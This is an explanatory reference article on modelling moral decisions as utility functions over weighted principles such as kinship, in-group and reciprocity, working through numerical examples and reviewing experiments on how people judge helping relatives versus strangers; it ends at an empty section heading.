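# Modelling Moral Choice as a Utility Function over Weighted Principles

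## What does it mean to treat a moral choice as maximising utility?

Some cognitive scientists describe moral decisions with a utility function, a tool from economics. It assigns a number to each of a person's options, and she chooses, or tends to choose, the option with the highest number. In the moral version, the number depends on how much she cares about general considerations such as family ties, past favours or the good of everyone. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) used such a function to explain how children could learn the morality of the adults around them. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fitted a similar function to people's judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare.

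### One dilemma in numbers

Suppose a woman can give away a sum of money once. Her sister has lost her job and needs the money. A charity could use it to help four strangers, who together would gain more than the sister would.

Psychologists would call this a moral dilemma: moral considerations favour each of two options, and she cannot take both. Philosophers often use a stricter definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* counts a dilemma as genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other, so that the person does wrong whatever she does. Plato's case of the borrowed weapon, whose owner has since gone out of his mind, fails that test because protecting people from harm matters more than returning the weapon. Sartre's student, torn between caring for his mother and leaving to fight the Germans, comes closer. A utility function cannot represent a dilemma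 in this strict sense, because either one option comes out highest or several tie and any of them is acceptable. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* makes the point in terms of reasons: if morality requires whatever the stronger reasons favour, it can require at most one of two competing acts. This reference therefore uses "dilemma" in the psychologists' looser sense.

A moral principle here is a general consideration that counts for or against an option. The two that bear on the woman's choice are kinship and concern for everyone. A weight is the number that measures how much a principle counts in her choices. Welfare is how well things go for one individual. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow it to include things such as achievement, knowledge, liberty or income as well as pleasure, as long as it all reduces to one number per person.

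Let the money raise the sister's welfare by 10 units and each stranger's by 5, which makes 20 for the four. Give concern for everyone a weight of 1, and kinship a further weight of 2. The sister is both a person and a relative, so both weights apply to her, and the gift to her scores 3 × 10 = 30. The gift to the charity scores 1 × 20 = 20. These two scores are utilities, numbers that a model gives to options so that a higher number means a more choiceworthy option. The woman gives the money to her sister. Had her kinship weight been 0.5, the sister would have scored 15 and the charity would have won. (Adding the contributions of the two principles is an assumption, and a substantial one.)

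The weights also fix an exchange rate, which is how much of one good makes up for losing a unit of another. With a kinship weight of 2, strangers must gain three units of welfare to make up for each unit the sister loses, so choosing the charity has the higher utility only if the strangers' total gain exceeds 30.

Experiments can measure rates of this kind. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes experiments in which people chose between earning more money with more electric shocks and earning less with fewer shocks. The shocks went sometimes to the chooser and sometimes to an anonymous stranger. In the model, the more harmful option's score is (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks. At κ = 0.5, one unit of money makes up for one shock; at κ = 0.75, it takes three. On average, people demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves.

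### Why this is not utilitarianism

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally. In the example, utilitarianism is the special case where kinship has zero weight. Someone who favours her sister three to one and an egoist who puts all the weight on herself both maximise utility as strictly as a utilitarian does.

The principles also don't have to concern welfare. In *The Right and the Good*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) imagined that keeping a promise to one man would bring him 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would bring someone else 1,001. He thought nobody would find it self-evident that the promise should be broken, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. A utility function can reproduce that verdict by including a term for the promise itself. If keeping one's word is worth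 50 units, keeping the promise scores 1,050, and breaking it is better only if it brings the other person more than that. A utilitarian, by contrast, can count a promise only through its effects, such as those on people's trust in one another.

The word "utility" is confusing because its meaning has changed. Broome's *‘Utility’* (1999) traces it from usefulness, to Bentham's sense of a tendency to produce happiness, to later economists' sense of a person's own good. In modern economic theory, as Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, one thing has greater utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it. Her preferences therefore maximise utility by definition, but this doesn't imply that she is better off. The woman who gives her savings to her sister may leave herself much poorer and still have chosen the option with the highest utility.

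### What the numbers mean

Numbers can represent even a complicated moral outlook. If they only need to show how a person ranks her options, the conditions are modest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states two. Completeness requires that for any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other. Transitivity requires that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then she ranks A at least as high as C. If there are finitely many options and her ranking meets both conditions, a utility function can always represent it.

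The proof assigns each option a number, the count of options that it ranks at least as high as, including itself. If A ranks at least as high as B, then by transitivity A ranks at least as high as everything that B does, so A's count cannot be lower. If A ranks strictly above B, A's count is higher because it includes A and B's does not. The construction fails without transitivity. If a person puts A above B, B above C and C above A, A's number would have to be greater than itself.

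How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness is satisfied automatically, since the woman must do something with the money. If it is a judgment that one option is better, she may have no such judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, it is doubtful that everyone can compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

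Ordinal utilities record only the order of the options, so scores of 2 and 1 carry the same information as 1,000 and 3. Cardinal utilities also record the distances between options, and the classic way to obtain them uses lotteries. Suppose the woman ranks helping her sister first, helping the strangers second and helping nobody last. If we assign 1 to the first and 0 to the last, we can offer her a choice between helping the strangers for certain and a gamble that helps her sister with probability p and nobody otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 3/4, helping the strangers has a utility of 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this method gives consistent results whenever her preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as with temperature, so 1, 4 and 5 would serve as well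 as 0, 3/4 and 1 because the ratio between the gaps is the same.

Even cardinal utilities don't show how one person's utility compares with another's. Two people can have identical utilities over the same options even though one cares a great deal and the other hardly at all. The example above added up the welfare of four strangers and compared it with the sister's, which makes sense only if everyone's welfare is measured on a common scale. The modeller has to assume that scale, because no theorem about one person's preferences provides it.

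### Choices that vary

People do not always choose the same way when they face the same dilemma twice. A random utility model allows for this: the person chooses the option with higher utility more often, but not always. For two options, A and B, the usual formula is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(U(A) − U(B))))

where P(A) is the probability that she chooses A, U(A) and U(B) are the utilities, exp is the exponential function, and b is a number, zero or greater, that says how closely her choices follow the utilities. The curve it traces is the logistic curve, an S that rises from 0 to 1 as A pulls ahead of B.

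When b is zero, the difference in utility has no effect and P(A) is one half. As b grows, the woman's choices become more predictable. If helping her sister has a utility of 30 and helping the charity 20, the difference is 10. She then helps her sister about 73 times in 100 at b = 0.1, and about 95 times at b = 0.3. As b increases without limit, the probability that she chooses the option with higher utility approaches 1, and the model becomes strict maximisation. If the two utilities are exactly equal, P(A) is one half for any b.

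One way to derive the formula is to assume that each option's utility includes a random error, and that she picks the option with the higher total at the moment of choice. The error may represent her own wavering, or things that matter to her but the observer cannot see. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula, and smaller errors mean a larger b.

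The formula needs more than ordinal utilities. Replacing 30 and 20 with 2 and 1 keeps the order but changes the predicted frequencies. However, doubling every utility while halving b changes nothing, so b and the scale of the utilities cannot be estimated separately from choices alone. Kim and colleagues leave b out of their formula, which effectively sets it to 1. A respondent who chooses very consistently then gets larger weights than a less consistent one, even if both would trade a doctor's life against a child's at the same rate, so the ratios between weights are safer to interpret than their sizes.

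### Three claims to keep apart

If such a function fits a person's choices well, an observer might conclude only that she chooses as if she were maximising it, whatever process produced her choices. This is the as-if reading. The process reading adds that she reaches her choices by weighing the principles, consciously or not. A third, moral claim is that people ought to choose what the function ranks highest.

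The as-if reading can be true while the process reading is false. A man might follow his father's rule of putting family first unless more than five strangers need the same help. He weighs nothing when he applies it, yet whenever he has to choose between one relative and some number of strangers, he chooses exactly as if he counted the relative's welfare five and a half times and added up the strangers'. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* leaves room for the same possibility in the general theory, since a different formula might match a person's psychology better. It adds that inference to the best explanation still seems to favour taking the utility function as a guide to what motivates that person. The strength of that inference depends on how weak the rival explanations are, and here the father's rule is an obvious rival.

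The shock experiments provide a real example. People's greater reluctance to profit from a stranger's pain than from their own might mean that the stranger's pain matters more to them, or that money earned by hurting someone is worth less to them. Both processes yield the same κ, and Yu and colleagues point out that the two can't be distinguished from the estimate alone. Brain imaging favoured the second explanation, because the more reluctant a person was to profit from others' pain, the more weakly a region involved in valuing rewards responded to money gained that way.

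The moral claim follows from neither of the others. A man's choices may fit a utility function perfectly, and he may compute that function carefully, even if he gives almost no weight to people of another ethnicity. Some philosophers have hoped to derive at least a norm of rationality from theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that such theorems cannot show that anyone should maximise expected utility. Even if they could, following a rule for pursuing one's aims consistently would not make those aims good.

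### Where the idea comes from

Kim and colleagues trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, whose *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) sets out a procedure for assessing an act. For each person the act affects, the assessor values the resulting pleasures and pains by features such as intensity, duration and certainty, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. The assessor then adds up the results for everyone. A sister counts in this sum only as one more person. Bentham was making a claim about morality rather than about how people decide. He did not expect anyone to go through the procedure before every moral judgment, though he wanted people to keep it in view.

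Unlike Bentham, Ross held that there are several basic moral principles. He listed duties of fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, and he complained that the utilitarians of his day ignored "the highly personal character of duty". Each duty is prima facie, meaning it settles what to do unless another consideration outweighs it. The right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. This closely resembles a utility function, but Ross denied that any general rules exist for comparing how stringent the duties are. Like Aristotle, he left the decision in each case to perception. A fixed table of weights is a general rule of the kind Ross rejected, so modellers who borrow his list of duties and his idea of balancing them have to find the weights somewhere else.

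Two more recent traditions showed how to find the weights. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, helps people make hard practical decisions, such as where to build an airport. An analyst scores each site on cost, noise, safety and so on, asks the decision-maker how much of one she would give up for another, and combines the answers into one utility. Discrete choice models instead start with choices people have already made and estimate the weights that best explain them. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the choice rule behind the logistic formula in 1959, and in the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden made it a standard way to estimate what travellers care about from how they travel.

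Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues take their choice rule from Luce. Their utility function resembles those that economists use for experimental games, in which a player cares about other players' payoffs as well as her own. They extend these functions so that she can care about some people more than others, depending on how she is related to each.

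## How do kinship and reciprocity become numbers in a choice?

The choice between the sister and the charity needed only two weights, one for kinship and one for concern for everyone. Most people have more kinds of ties. The woman's neighbour may have lent her money last year, and a stranger may belong to her church. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give each person weights on six principles and use them to calculate how much anyone else's welfare counts in that person's choices.

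### Adding other people's welfare

The construction begins with someone who cares only about herself, so her utility, U0, equals her own welfare. She would not give up a little so that someone else could gain a lot. She also has no way to choose between other people. If she can give a gift to either her sister or a stranger without losing anything herself, both options leave her utility unchanged.

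The next step adds other people's welfare to her own. For a person i, the new utility is

U1(i) = (1 − g) × U0(i) + g × Σ a(i,j) × U0(j)

where the sum runs over every other person j, and a(i,j) is the value that i places on j's welfare. The number g lies between 0 and 1 and divides i's concern between herself and everyone else. If g is 0, she is the selfish person again. If g is 0.5 and she values someone at 1, a unit of welfare for that person counts exactly as much as a unit for herself.

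Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this kind of function recursive because one person's utility depends on other people's utilities. The step can repeat. At the next level, the woman would care about her sister's U1, which already includes some concern for the sister's best friend. The friend would then count twice, once in her own right and once as someone the sister cares about. An appendix to the paper describes these higher levels, but the simulations use U1.

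### The six principles

A list of values for particular people would be enough to run the model so far, but it would not explain where the values come from. The six principles supply them. Each one picks out a kind of relationship:

- Self: the person's relation to herself.
- Kin: relatives.
- In-group: people who share an affiliation that the culture or the situation makes morally relevant, such as nationality, religion, ethnicity or gender.
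- All people: everyone other than herself.
- Direct reciprocity: particular people she cooperates with, such as friends and neighbours.
- Indirect reciprocity: members of a wider cooperative community, such as friends of friends or employees of the same organisation.

For each principle p there is a function f(p,i,j), which equals 1 if the relationship holds between i and j and 0 if it doesn't. The value of j to i is then

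a(i,j) = phi(i,j) + Σ w(p) × f(p,i,j)

where w(p) is i's weight on principle p, and phi(i,j) is a term for personal feelings, which we can set to zero for now. In words, a person's value is the sum of the weights on all the ties that apply to him. The weights are positive and add up to one. Since "all people" applies to everybody, its weight is the least that anyone can be worth.

The weight on self enters the choice through g, which equals 1 − w(self). It adds nothing to the value of anyone else, because its function equals 1 only when i and j are the same person. In the formula for U1, her own welfare is multiplied by 1 − g, which is therefore w(self). Because the six weights add up to one, g is also the total of the other five, so she cannot care more about herself without caring less about some other principle.

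This arrangement limits altruism more than it may seem to. Another person's welfare enters an agent's utility multiplied by g × a(i,j). If phi is zero, a(i,j) is at most g, which it reaches when all five of the other weights apply, so the multiplier is at most g². If the agent's self weight is 0.4, g is 0.6, and even a relative who belongs to her group, exchanges favours with her and works for the same organisation gets a multiplier of only 0.36, less than her own 0.4. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe people with a g above 0.5 as valuing others more than themselves. That can be true of other people taken together, but a single person can outweigh her only if her self weight is below about 0.38.

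The model treats relationships crudely, as either present or absent. A twin and a second cousin therefore count equally once both qualify as kin, whereas in biologists' models of kin selection, help depends on how closely two individuals are related. Relationships are also symmetric, so friendship always runs both ways, but the two people can give it different weights. If one sister puts a weight of 0.3 on kinship and the other 0.05, the first will make sacrifices for the second that the second would not make for her.

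### The sister and the stranger

Suppose the woman's weights are 0.4 on self, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on in-group, 0.05 on all people, 0.1 on direct reciprocity and 0.05 on indirect reciprocity. These numbers are invented because the main results of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues are simulations of imaginary societies, which don't estimate real people's weights. With phi at zero, these weights give the following values.

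| Person | Ties that apply | Value | Gain that matches 10 units for the sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | kin, in-group, all people | 0.45 | 10 |
| Neighbour who returns favours | direct reciprocity, in-group, all people | 0.25 | 18 |
| Foreign colleague at the same firm | indirect reciprocity, all people | 0.10 | 45 |
| Foreign stranger | all people | 0.05 | 90 |

She can now give 10 units of welfare to her sister or 50 to the stranger. Neither choice affects her own welfare, so it drops out of the comparison. Helping her sister has a utility of 0.6 × 0.45 × 10 = 2.7, and helping the stranger has a utility of 0.6 × 0.05 × 50 = 1.5, a difference of 1.2. If b, which measures how closely choices follow utilities, is 1, the logistic formula predicts that she helps her sister about 77% of the time.

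One unit of gain for her sister counts as much as nine for the stranger, so she is indifferent when the stranger stands to gain 90 units. At 100 units, helping the stranger has the higher utility, though she still helps her sister about 43% of the time. If b were 5, as in the simulations, the 77% in the original choice would rise to 99.8%.

If an option's result is uncertain, the model multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. If there is an even chance that creditors will seize the sister's money before she benefits from it, helping her has an expected utility of 1.35, slightly less than the 1.5 for helping the stranger. The probability of choosing her is then about 46%.

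The calculation changes again when the woman has to give up some of her own welfare to help. A unit of her own welfare has a weight of 0.4, a unit of her sister's has a weight of 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and a unit of the stranger's has a weight of 0.03. Her sister's welfare therefore counts 0.27 / 0.4 = 0.675 times as much as her own, and the stranger's counts 0.03 / 0.4 = 0.075 times as much. She would give up at most 6.75 units of her own welfare to bring her sister 10 units, and at most 0.75 to bring a stranger 10 units.

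Half of the simulated society's choices are of this kind. Someone can do nothing, or can lose an amount A so that another person gains A + B, where A and B are drawn independently from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. The loss as a fraction of the gain is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a strict maximiser with the woman's weights would help her sister in 67.5% of these choices and a stranger in 7.5%. In the other half, she allocates welfare to one of two other people, and her own is not at stake.

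Psychologists call this ratio the "welfare tradeoff ratio" and have measured it in real people. Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others*, asked college students in the United States and Argentina, and Shuar and Tsimane villagers in the Amazon, to make hypothetical choices between a benefit for themselves and one for a particular other person. A student who lets a friend have $75 when it costs her $34, but keeps the money when it would cost her $49, has a ratio between 0.45 and 0.65. In three of the four societies, people's ratios differed by category of recipient, such as friend or acquaintance.

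That is decent evidence that people attach something like a value to each person they deal with, but much weaker evidence of how they arrive at that value. Delton and colleagues argue that the mind has to combine different considerations into one number, because a woman cannot both help a man because he is her brother and refuse to help him because he is stingy. But they also point out that the exact computation is unknown, including how the mind weighs kinship against generosity. In the table above, a sister who also returned favours would be worth 0.55, exactly 0.1 more than one who did not, but the measured ratios do not show that people add in this way.

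### Feelings about one person

The term phi(i,j) represents whatever i feels about j that the principles don't explain. The main example is a small child's attachment to the person who looks after her, which exists before the child has any real moral principles. Adults have such attachments too. If the woman falls in love with the foreign stranger and her phi towards him is 0.4, his value to her rises from 0.05 to 0.45, the same as her sister's.

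An observer who saw only how she treated these two people could not tell the attachment from the kinship. The difference appears with third parties. Her kin weight of 0.3 applies to every relative she has, while her phi of 0.4 applies to one man and does nothing for his brother. (Attachments can also change the weights over time, but within a single choice they only change the value of their object.)

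Phi can be negative, which is necessary to represent hatred. Because all the weights are positive, an enemy without a phi of his own would still be worth 0.05 to the woman, the same as any other foreign stranger. In some of their simulations, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give a hated person a phi of −1. That would lower the enemy's value to −0.95, and the woman would then accept a loss of up to 1.4 units to make him lose one. Feelings this strong put a(i,j) well outside its specified range of 0 to 1, so either the range or the formula needs amending.

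### People she has never met

Suppose the woman learns that she has a half-brother. He is kin, and if he also belongs to her group, he is immediately worth 0.45 to her. If she instead had a separate value for each person, she would have none for him, and she could not work it out from her sister's value.

The number of separate values also grows quickly as a society gets larger. In the simulated society of 20 members, giving each member a value for each of the other 19 takes 380 numbers, whereas giving each member six weights takes 120. A twenty-first member would add 40 separate values, 20 for how he values the others and 20 for how they value him. With weights, he would add only six, and nobody else's weights would have to change as long as everyone knows how he is related to them.

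Comparing people's weights can also show agreement that we would miss by comparing how much they value particular individuals. Two women who each adore their own brother and care little about the other's value the two men in opposite ways, but their weights may be identical. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect people in one culture to agree more about principles than about particular individuals, which is part of why a child who has watched only a few adults can make good guesses about the rest.

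All this depends on knowing which relationships exist. The authors assume that anyone can see who is kin to whom and who shares a group, but an onlooker has to infer reciprocal relationships from how people behave. Who counts as in-group also matters a great deal, and the weights do not determine it. If the woman came to regard the stranger as one of her own group, perhaps because they share a religion, his value would triple to 0.15, and he would need to gain only 30 units, instead of 90, to match 10 for her sister.

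### Reciprocity without a fixed strategy

Most earlier models of reciprocity describe a rule for playing one particular game. The best known is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. This rule works in that game but doesn't apply to others. Kleiman-Weiner explains in *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”* that learning to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma does not teach agents to be generous in a dictator game, where one player decides how much the other gets. Someone who gives her partner's welfare a weight of 0.25 can use that weight to choose in both games, and also to decide whether to drive him to the airport.

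To stay this general, the model treats a tie of direct reciprocity as either present or absent, and while it is present, what the partner did last week makes no difference. The model also leaves out planning ahead. If the woman helps her neighbour partly because she will want a favour from him next month, her weight on direct reciprocity has to cover both that motive and her gratitude.

How people reciprocate seems to depend on what an act reveals about the person who did it. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, accept that a weight on the other person's payoff approximates decisions about helping well, but they argue that people keep revising their view of how much others value them. If someone ruins your scarf by wiping tomato juice off her face, you will be angry, because her act suggests that she will treat you badly in future. You may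 not be angry at all if she ruins it to stop her child's bleeding, since that doesn't suggest she will treat you badly.

The later model in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) makes reciprocity a matter of degree. An agent's utility is its own payoff plus each other person's payoff multiplied by the agent's degree of belief that the person has the same utility function. This belief starts at 0.5, so an agent that can pay 1 to give a newcomer 3 computes −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and pays. If the belief falls below one third, the agent keeps its money.

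How much a refusal changes Bob's belief about Alice depends on context. If Alice refuses to help Bob out of the blue, he concludes that she is probably selfish. If he has just refused to help her, her refusal is weaker evidence, because a reciprocator would have done the same. In simulated evolution, an agent that reasons this way outcompeted tit-for-tat and similar strategies, and it sustained cooperation under more conditions. This is evidence that such a disposition could spread, but not that people have it. The agent also has no weights for kin or group, so nobody could use it to compare a sister with a loyal friend.

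### What the authors leave out

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say their implementation is incomplete and unlikely to be fully correct. One omission is rules of the form "do not do X", which forbid an act whatever its consequences. U1 depends only on how much welfare people end up with, so lying to get the sister her 10 units has the same utility as giving them to her honestly.

Their appendix suggests a way to fix this by subtracting a penalty from U0 when an act breaks a rule the person cares about. If the woman's penalty for lying is 5, it lowers her utility by 0.4 × 5 = 2. Lying to help her sister then scores 0.7 instead of 2.7, which is less than the stranger's 1.5. Because her utility includes her sister's U0, she also takes some account of the rules her sister cares about. But a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty, just as it can outweigh the 50 units for keeping a promise in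 Ross's case. If the sister stood to gain 15 units rather than 10, the lie would again have the higher utility.

The model also leaves out proportion, which people use when they reward merit or effort and when they punish. Suppose two strangers have finished a job, one of them did three quarters of the work, and the woman has to divide 100 units of welfare between them. Each stranger has a value of 0.05, so every possible division has a utility of 0.6 × 0.05 × 100 = 3. Giving 75 units to the one who did more is no better than splitting them equally or giving all 100 to the other. If she were dividing money, an equal split might have a higher utility, because an extra pound usually does more for someone who has less, but that reason has nothing to do with what either stranger deserves.

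The authors also assume that all goods convert into a single currency, although they acknowledge that people may treat some goods as not exchangeable for others. They take each person's welfare as given. A fuller model would have to explain how people learn what contributes to welfare. Cultures disagree about that, as well as about whose welfare matters.

Finally, the weights stay the same across situations. The paper's example is a parent who may favour her own child on most days but owes every child the same care when she chaperones a school trip. Her kin weight on the trip should be zero rather than 0.3, but zero would be wrong at home. A modeller could give her separate weights for each role, but then her conduct at home would be a poor guide to how she would treat the children on the trip.

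## Do ties to kin and friends act as fixed weights?

The parent on the school trip is a problem for any model in which kinship adds the same amount to someone's value in every situation. She might be a rare exception, or relationships might generally affect value in some way other than adding a constant. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge how others treat relatives, friends and strangers.

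### Helping a cousin or a stranger

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, asked Americans to rate the characters in short stories. In one story, John helps a new tenant down the hall move her furniture in. In some versions she is a stranger, and in others she is a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In a third set of versions, a stranger and the cousin are both moving in, and John helps only one of them.

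In the first study, 209 people rated the helpers from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). When only one person needed help, those who helped a stranger averaged 6.27 and those who helped a relative 6.07. When a relative and a stranger both needed help, those who chose the relative averaged 5.35 and those who chose the stranger 4.91. Kinship lowered the helper's rating when one person needed help and raised it when both did. A second study, with 193 people, found the same reversal.

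The next three studies added versions in which John stays in his apartment and plays video games. Readers judged him more harshly if the person he ignored was his cousin.

The preference for relatives when the helper must choose appeared in all five studies, at least in everyday settings like John's. The extra credit for helping a stranger when nobody else needs help is less certain. It was not statistically significant in the everyday stories of the last three studies, although it did appear in the pooled results. The stories probably understate the effect of kinship, because the relatives were mostly cousins or more distant and had lost touch with the helper. This was meant to keep readers from assuming that the helper was repaying past favours. The studies did not test friends.

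### Credit and obligation

These findings are consistent with using the utility function to predict what John will do, since a man with a positive kin weight should tend to help his cousin. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also want the function to explain moral judgments. The simplest extension is that observers apply their own weights and approve more of acts with higher utility. If an observer gives everyone a weight of 1 and relatives a further 2, ten units of help score 30 for a cousin and 10 for a stranger. She should then think better of John for helping his cousin than for helping a stranger, whether both need help or only one does. This prediction fits the stories in which he chooses and those in which he does nothing, but not those in which only one person needs help.

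McManus and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people owe strangers less help than they owe relatives, or none, so helping a stranger goes further beyond duty. In the fourth study, 305 people also rated, from 1 to 9, how far the helper had fulfilled an obligation. When only one person needed help, participants rated helping a relative higher for obligation than helping a stranger (6.89 against 6.52), but gave the two helpers practically the same moral rating (7.63 for helping a relative and 7.73 for helping a stranger).

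A single measure of what John owes each person can produce all these patterns if we add a rule for turning it into credit. Suppose an observer gives John 10 points for helping, subtracts what he owed the person he helped, and subtracts twice what he owed anyone he left without help. Say he owes his cousin 3 points and a stranger 1.

- If only one person needs help, he earns 7 points for helping his cousin and 9 for helping a stranger.
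- If he does nothing, he gets −6 for ignoring his cousin and −2 for ignoring a stranger.
- If both need help, he earns 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 for choosing his cousin and 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 for choosing the stranger.

Without the doubling, he would earn 6 for either choice. So one kinship number may be enough, but the model still has to represent obligation and credit separately.

This rule is only an illustration, and it predicts the direction of the effects better than their size. It implies that the relative's lead when John must choose equals the gap between the two kinds of neglect minus the stranger's lead when only one person needs help. In the fourth study, that gives 0.52 − 0.10 = 0.42, but the actual lead was 0.54. In the third, it gives 0.05, but the actual lead was 0.44. Rating scales are too crude for exact arithmetic, but turning down a relative in favour of a stranger seems to look worse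 than the rule predicts.

Observers might instead be inferring John's own weights. Helping a stranger suggests that he cares about people in general, but helping a stranger instead of his cousin suggests that he cares too little about his family. This explanation also needs more than a kin weight, because observers must have some idea of how much John ought to care about his family.

### When the helper has a role

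The fifth study comes closest to the school trip. About half of its 388 participants read everyday stories like John's, and the rest read stories in which the helper's role called for impartiality. In one of these, a professor called Debbie gets emails from two students who want to discuss graduate school on their only day off. One is a stranger and the other is her cousin's daughter, and Debbie arranges to meet only one. The table shows average ratings of the helper's moral goodness on a 1–7 scale.

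| What the helper did | Everyday setting: stranger | Everyday setting: relative | Impartial role: stranger | Impartial role: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the only person in need | 6.22 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 5.75 |
| Helped this person instead of the other | 4.56 | 5.33 | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Failed to help the only person in need | 3.81 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.33 |

When the professor had to choose, readers preferred her to meet the stranger rather than her relative. If her role had only reduced the kin weight to zero, they should have been indifferent between the two choices, as they were when she helped nobody. They also thought slightly less of her for helping her relative when no other student had asked. A role like this seems to make kinship grounds for suspicion rather than a reason to help, perhaps because readers take the help as a sign of favouritism.

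Even setting the chaperone's kin weight to zero doesn't determine how she will behave. The six weights in the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues must add up to one, so if her kin weight falls from 0.3 to zero, some other weight has to rise, and the theory has no rule for deciding which. Suppose she has the same weights as the woman in the earlier example, and all the children belong to her in-group. At home, her own child is worth 0.45 to her and another child 0.15. If the spare 0.3 goes to the principle of concern for all people, every child on the trip is worth 0.45, and she looks after them all as she would her own. If it goes to her self weight, that weight rises to 0.7 and every child is worth 0.15, so she is a bad chaperone even though she is just as impartial among the children.

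### What people expect from different relationships

The model also assumes that a relationship changes how much someone's welfare counts, whatever the kind of benefit or harm. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, found that people expect different things from different relationships. In their study, 423 Americans rated how far each of 20 relationships should involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. Scores near 100 mean a strong expectation, and negative scores mean the relationship should not involve that element.

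Housemates scored 87 for reciprocity but only 25 for care. A boss and an employee scored 85 for hierarchy and 8 for care. Romantic partners scored 95 for mating, 92 for care and 85 for reciprocity.

A separate sample of 1,320 people then judged how wrong everyday acts would be, such as walking away from someone who is crying or refusing a boss's reasonable order. Each participant considered only one relationship. A model based on the expectations the first group reported explained 69% of the variation in the second group's average judgments, compared with 44% for models based on genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence.

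These results are hard to capture with one weight per person. Refusing a reasonable order may be wrong even if it hardly affects the boss's welfare, and putting more weight on his welfare would not explain why. A modeller could instead assign a number to each kind of expectation in each relationship, but 20 relationships and four kinds of expectation would require 80 numbers, and a model with that many could fit almost any set of judgments. Earp and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring expectations in one group of people and using them to predict the judgments of another.

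The more two relationships differed in how much care people expected, the more judgments about failures of care differed between them. Reciprocity did not show this pattern, although Earp and colleagues had predicted it would. They suggest this is because they had combined the reciprocity of business partners, who keep track of what each has given, with that of friends, who respond to each other's needs without keeping track. The direct reciprocity principle of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, which covers both friends and neighbours, has the same ambiguity.

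The study measured only judgments of wrongness, so it cannot show whether the same expectations explain the extra credit for helping strangers. The expectations may also vary between cultures. Earp and colleagues cite earlier research in which Hindu participants in Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider range of people than participants in New Haven did.

### One number for each person

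Research on welfare trade-off ratios provides better support for a simple weight. Delton and colleagues gave students series of ten choices in which the amount for a friend or acquaintance stayed the same and the student's own amount varied. A student with a definite ratio should give up the money when her own amount is below some threshold and keep it when it is above. The best single threshold in each series fitted about 97% of choices in the United States and 94% in Argentina, whereas random answers would have averaged 71%. The ratios also agreed closely across series, even though the other person's amount ranged from $19 to $75.

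A single number describes quite well how a student treats a particular person in one sitting, but it is less clear that kinship adds a constant to that number. The American students' average ratio was 0.62 for friends and 0.34 for acquaintances, and the Argentines' averages were 0.75 and 0.50. But among the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon, the average was about 0.45 for siblings, friends and acquaintances alike.

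Delton and colleagues suggest that alliances with acquaintances are especially valuable where homicide rates have been high, and that Shuar siblings of the same sex can be rivals for mates as well as allies. Both explanations are plausible, but they had not predicted the result. If kinship does add a constant, something else must have cancelled it out.

People also seem to assume that others have such ratios. Quillien and colleagues showed participants two choices by an imaginary acquaintance and asked them to predict five more. For example, the acquaintance might give up $12 so that the participant could have $31, and $2 so that the participant could have $92. The participant would then predict whether the acquaintance would also give up $27 so that the participant could have $30. In two studies, with 63 and 67 participants, average predictions correlated at 0.98 and 0.99 with those of a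 statistical model that estimates one ratio for each acquaintance.

Participants' anger depended on more than what they had gained or lost. Each selfish acquaintance took $60 in total and cost the participant $35, but participants were angrier with those whose choices implied a lower ratio, such as one who took $1 for himself when he could have let the participant have $35. This is good evidence about how people interpret each other's choices, but it doesn't show that people really have stable ratios, because the acquaintances were invented and the experiment never changed the setting.

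### Letting weights depend on context

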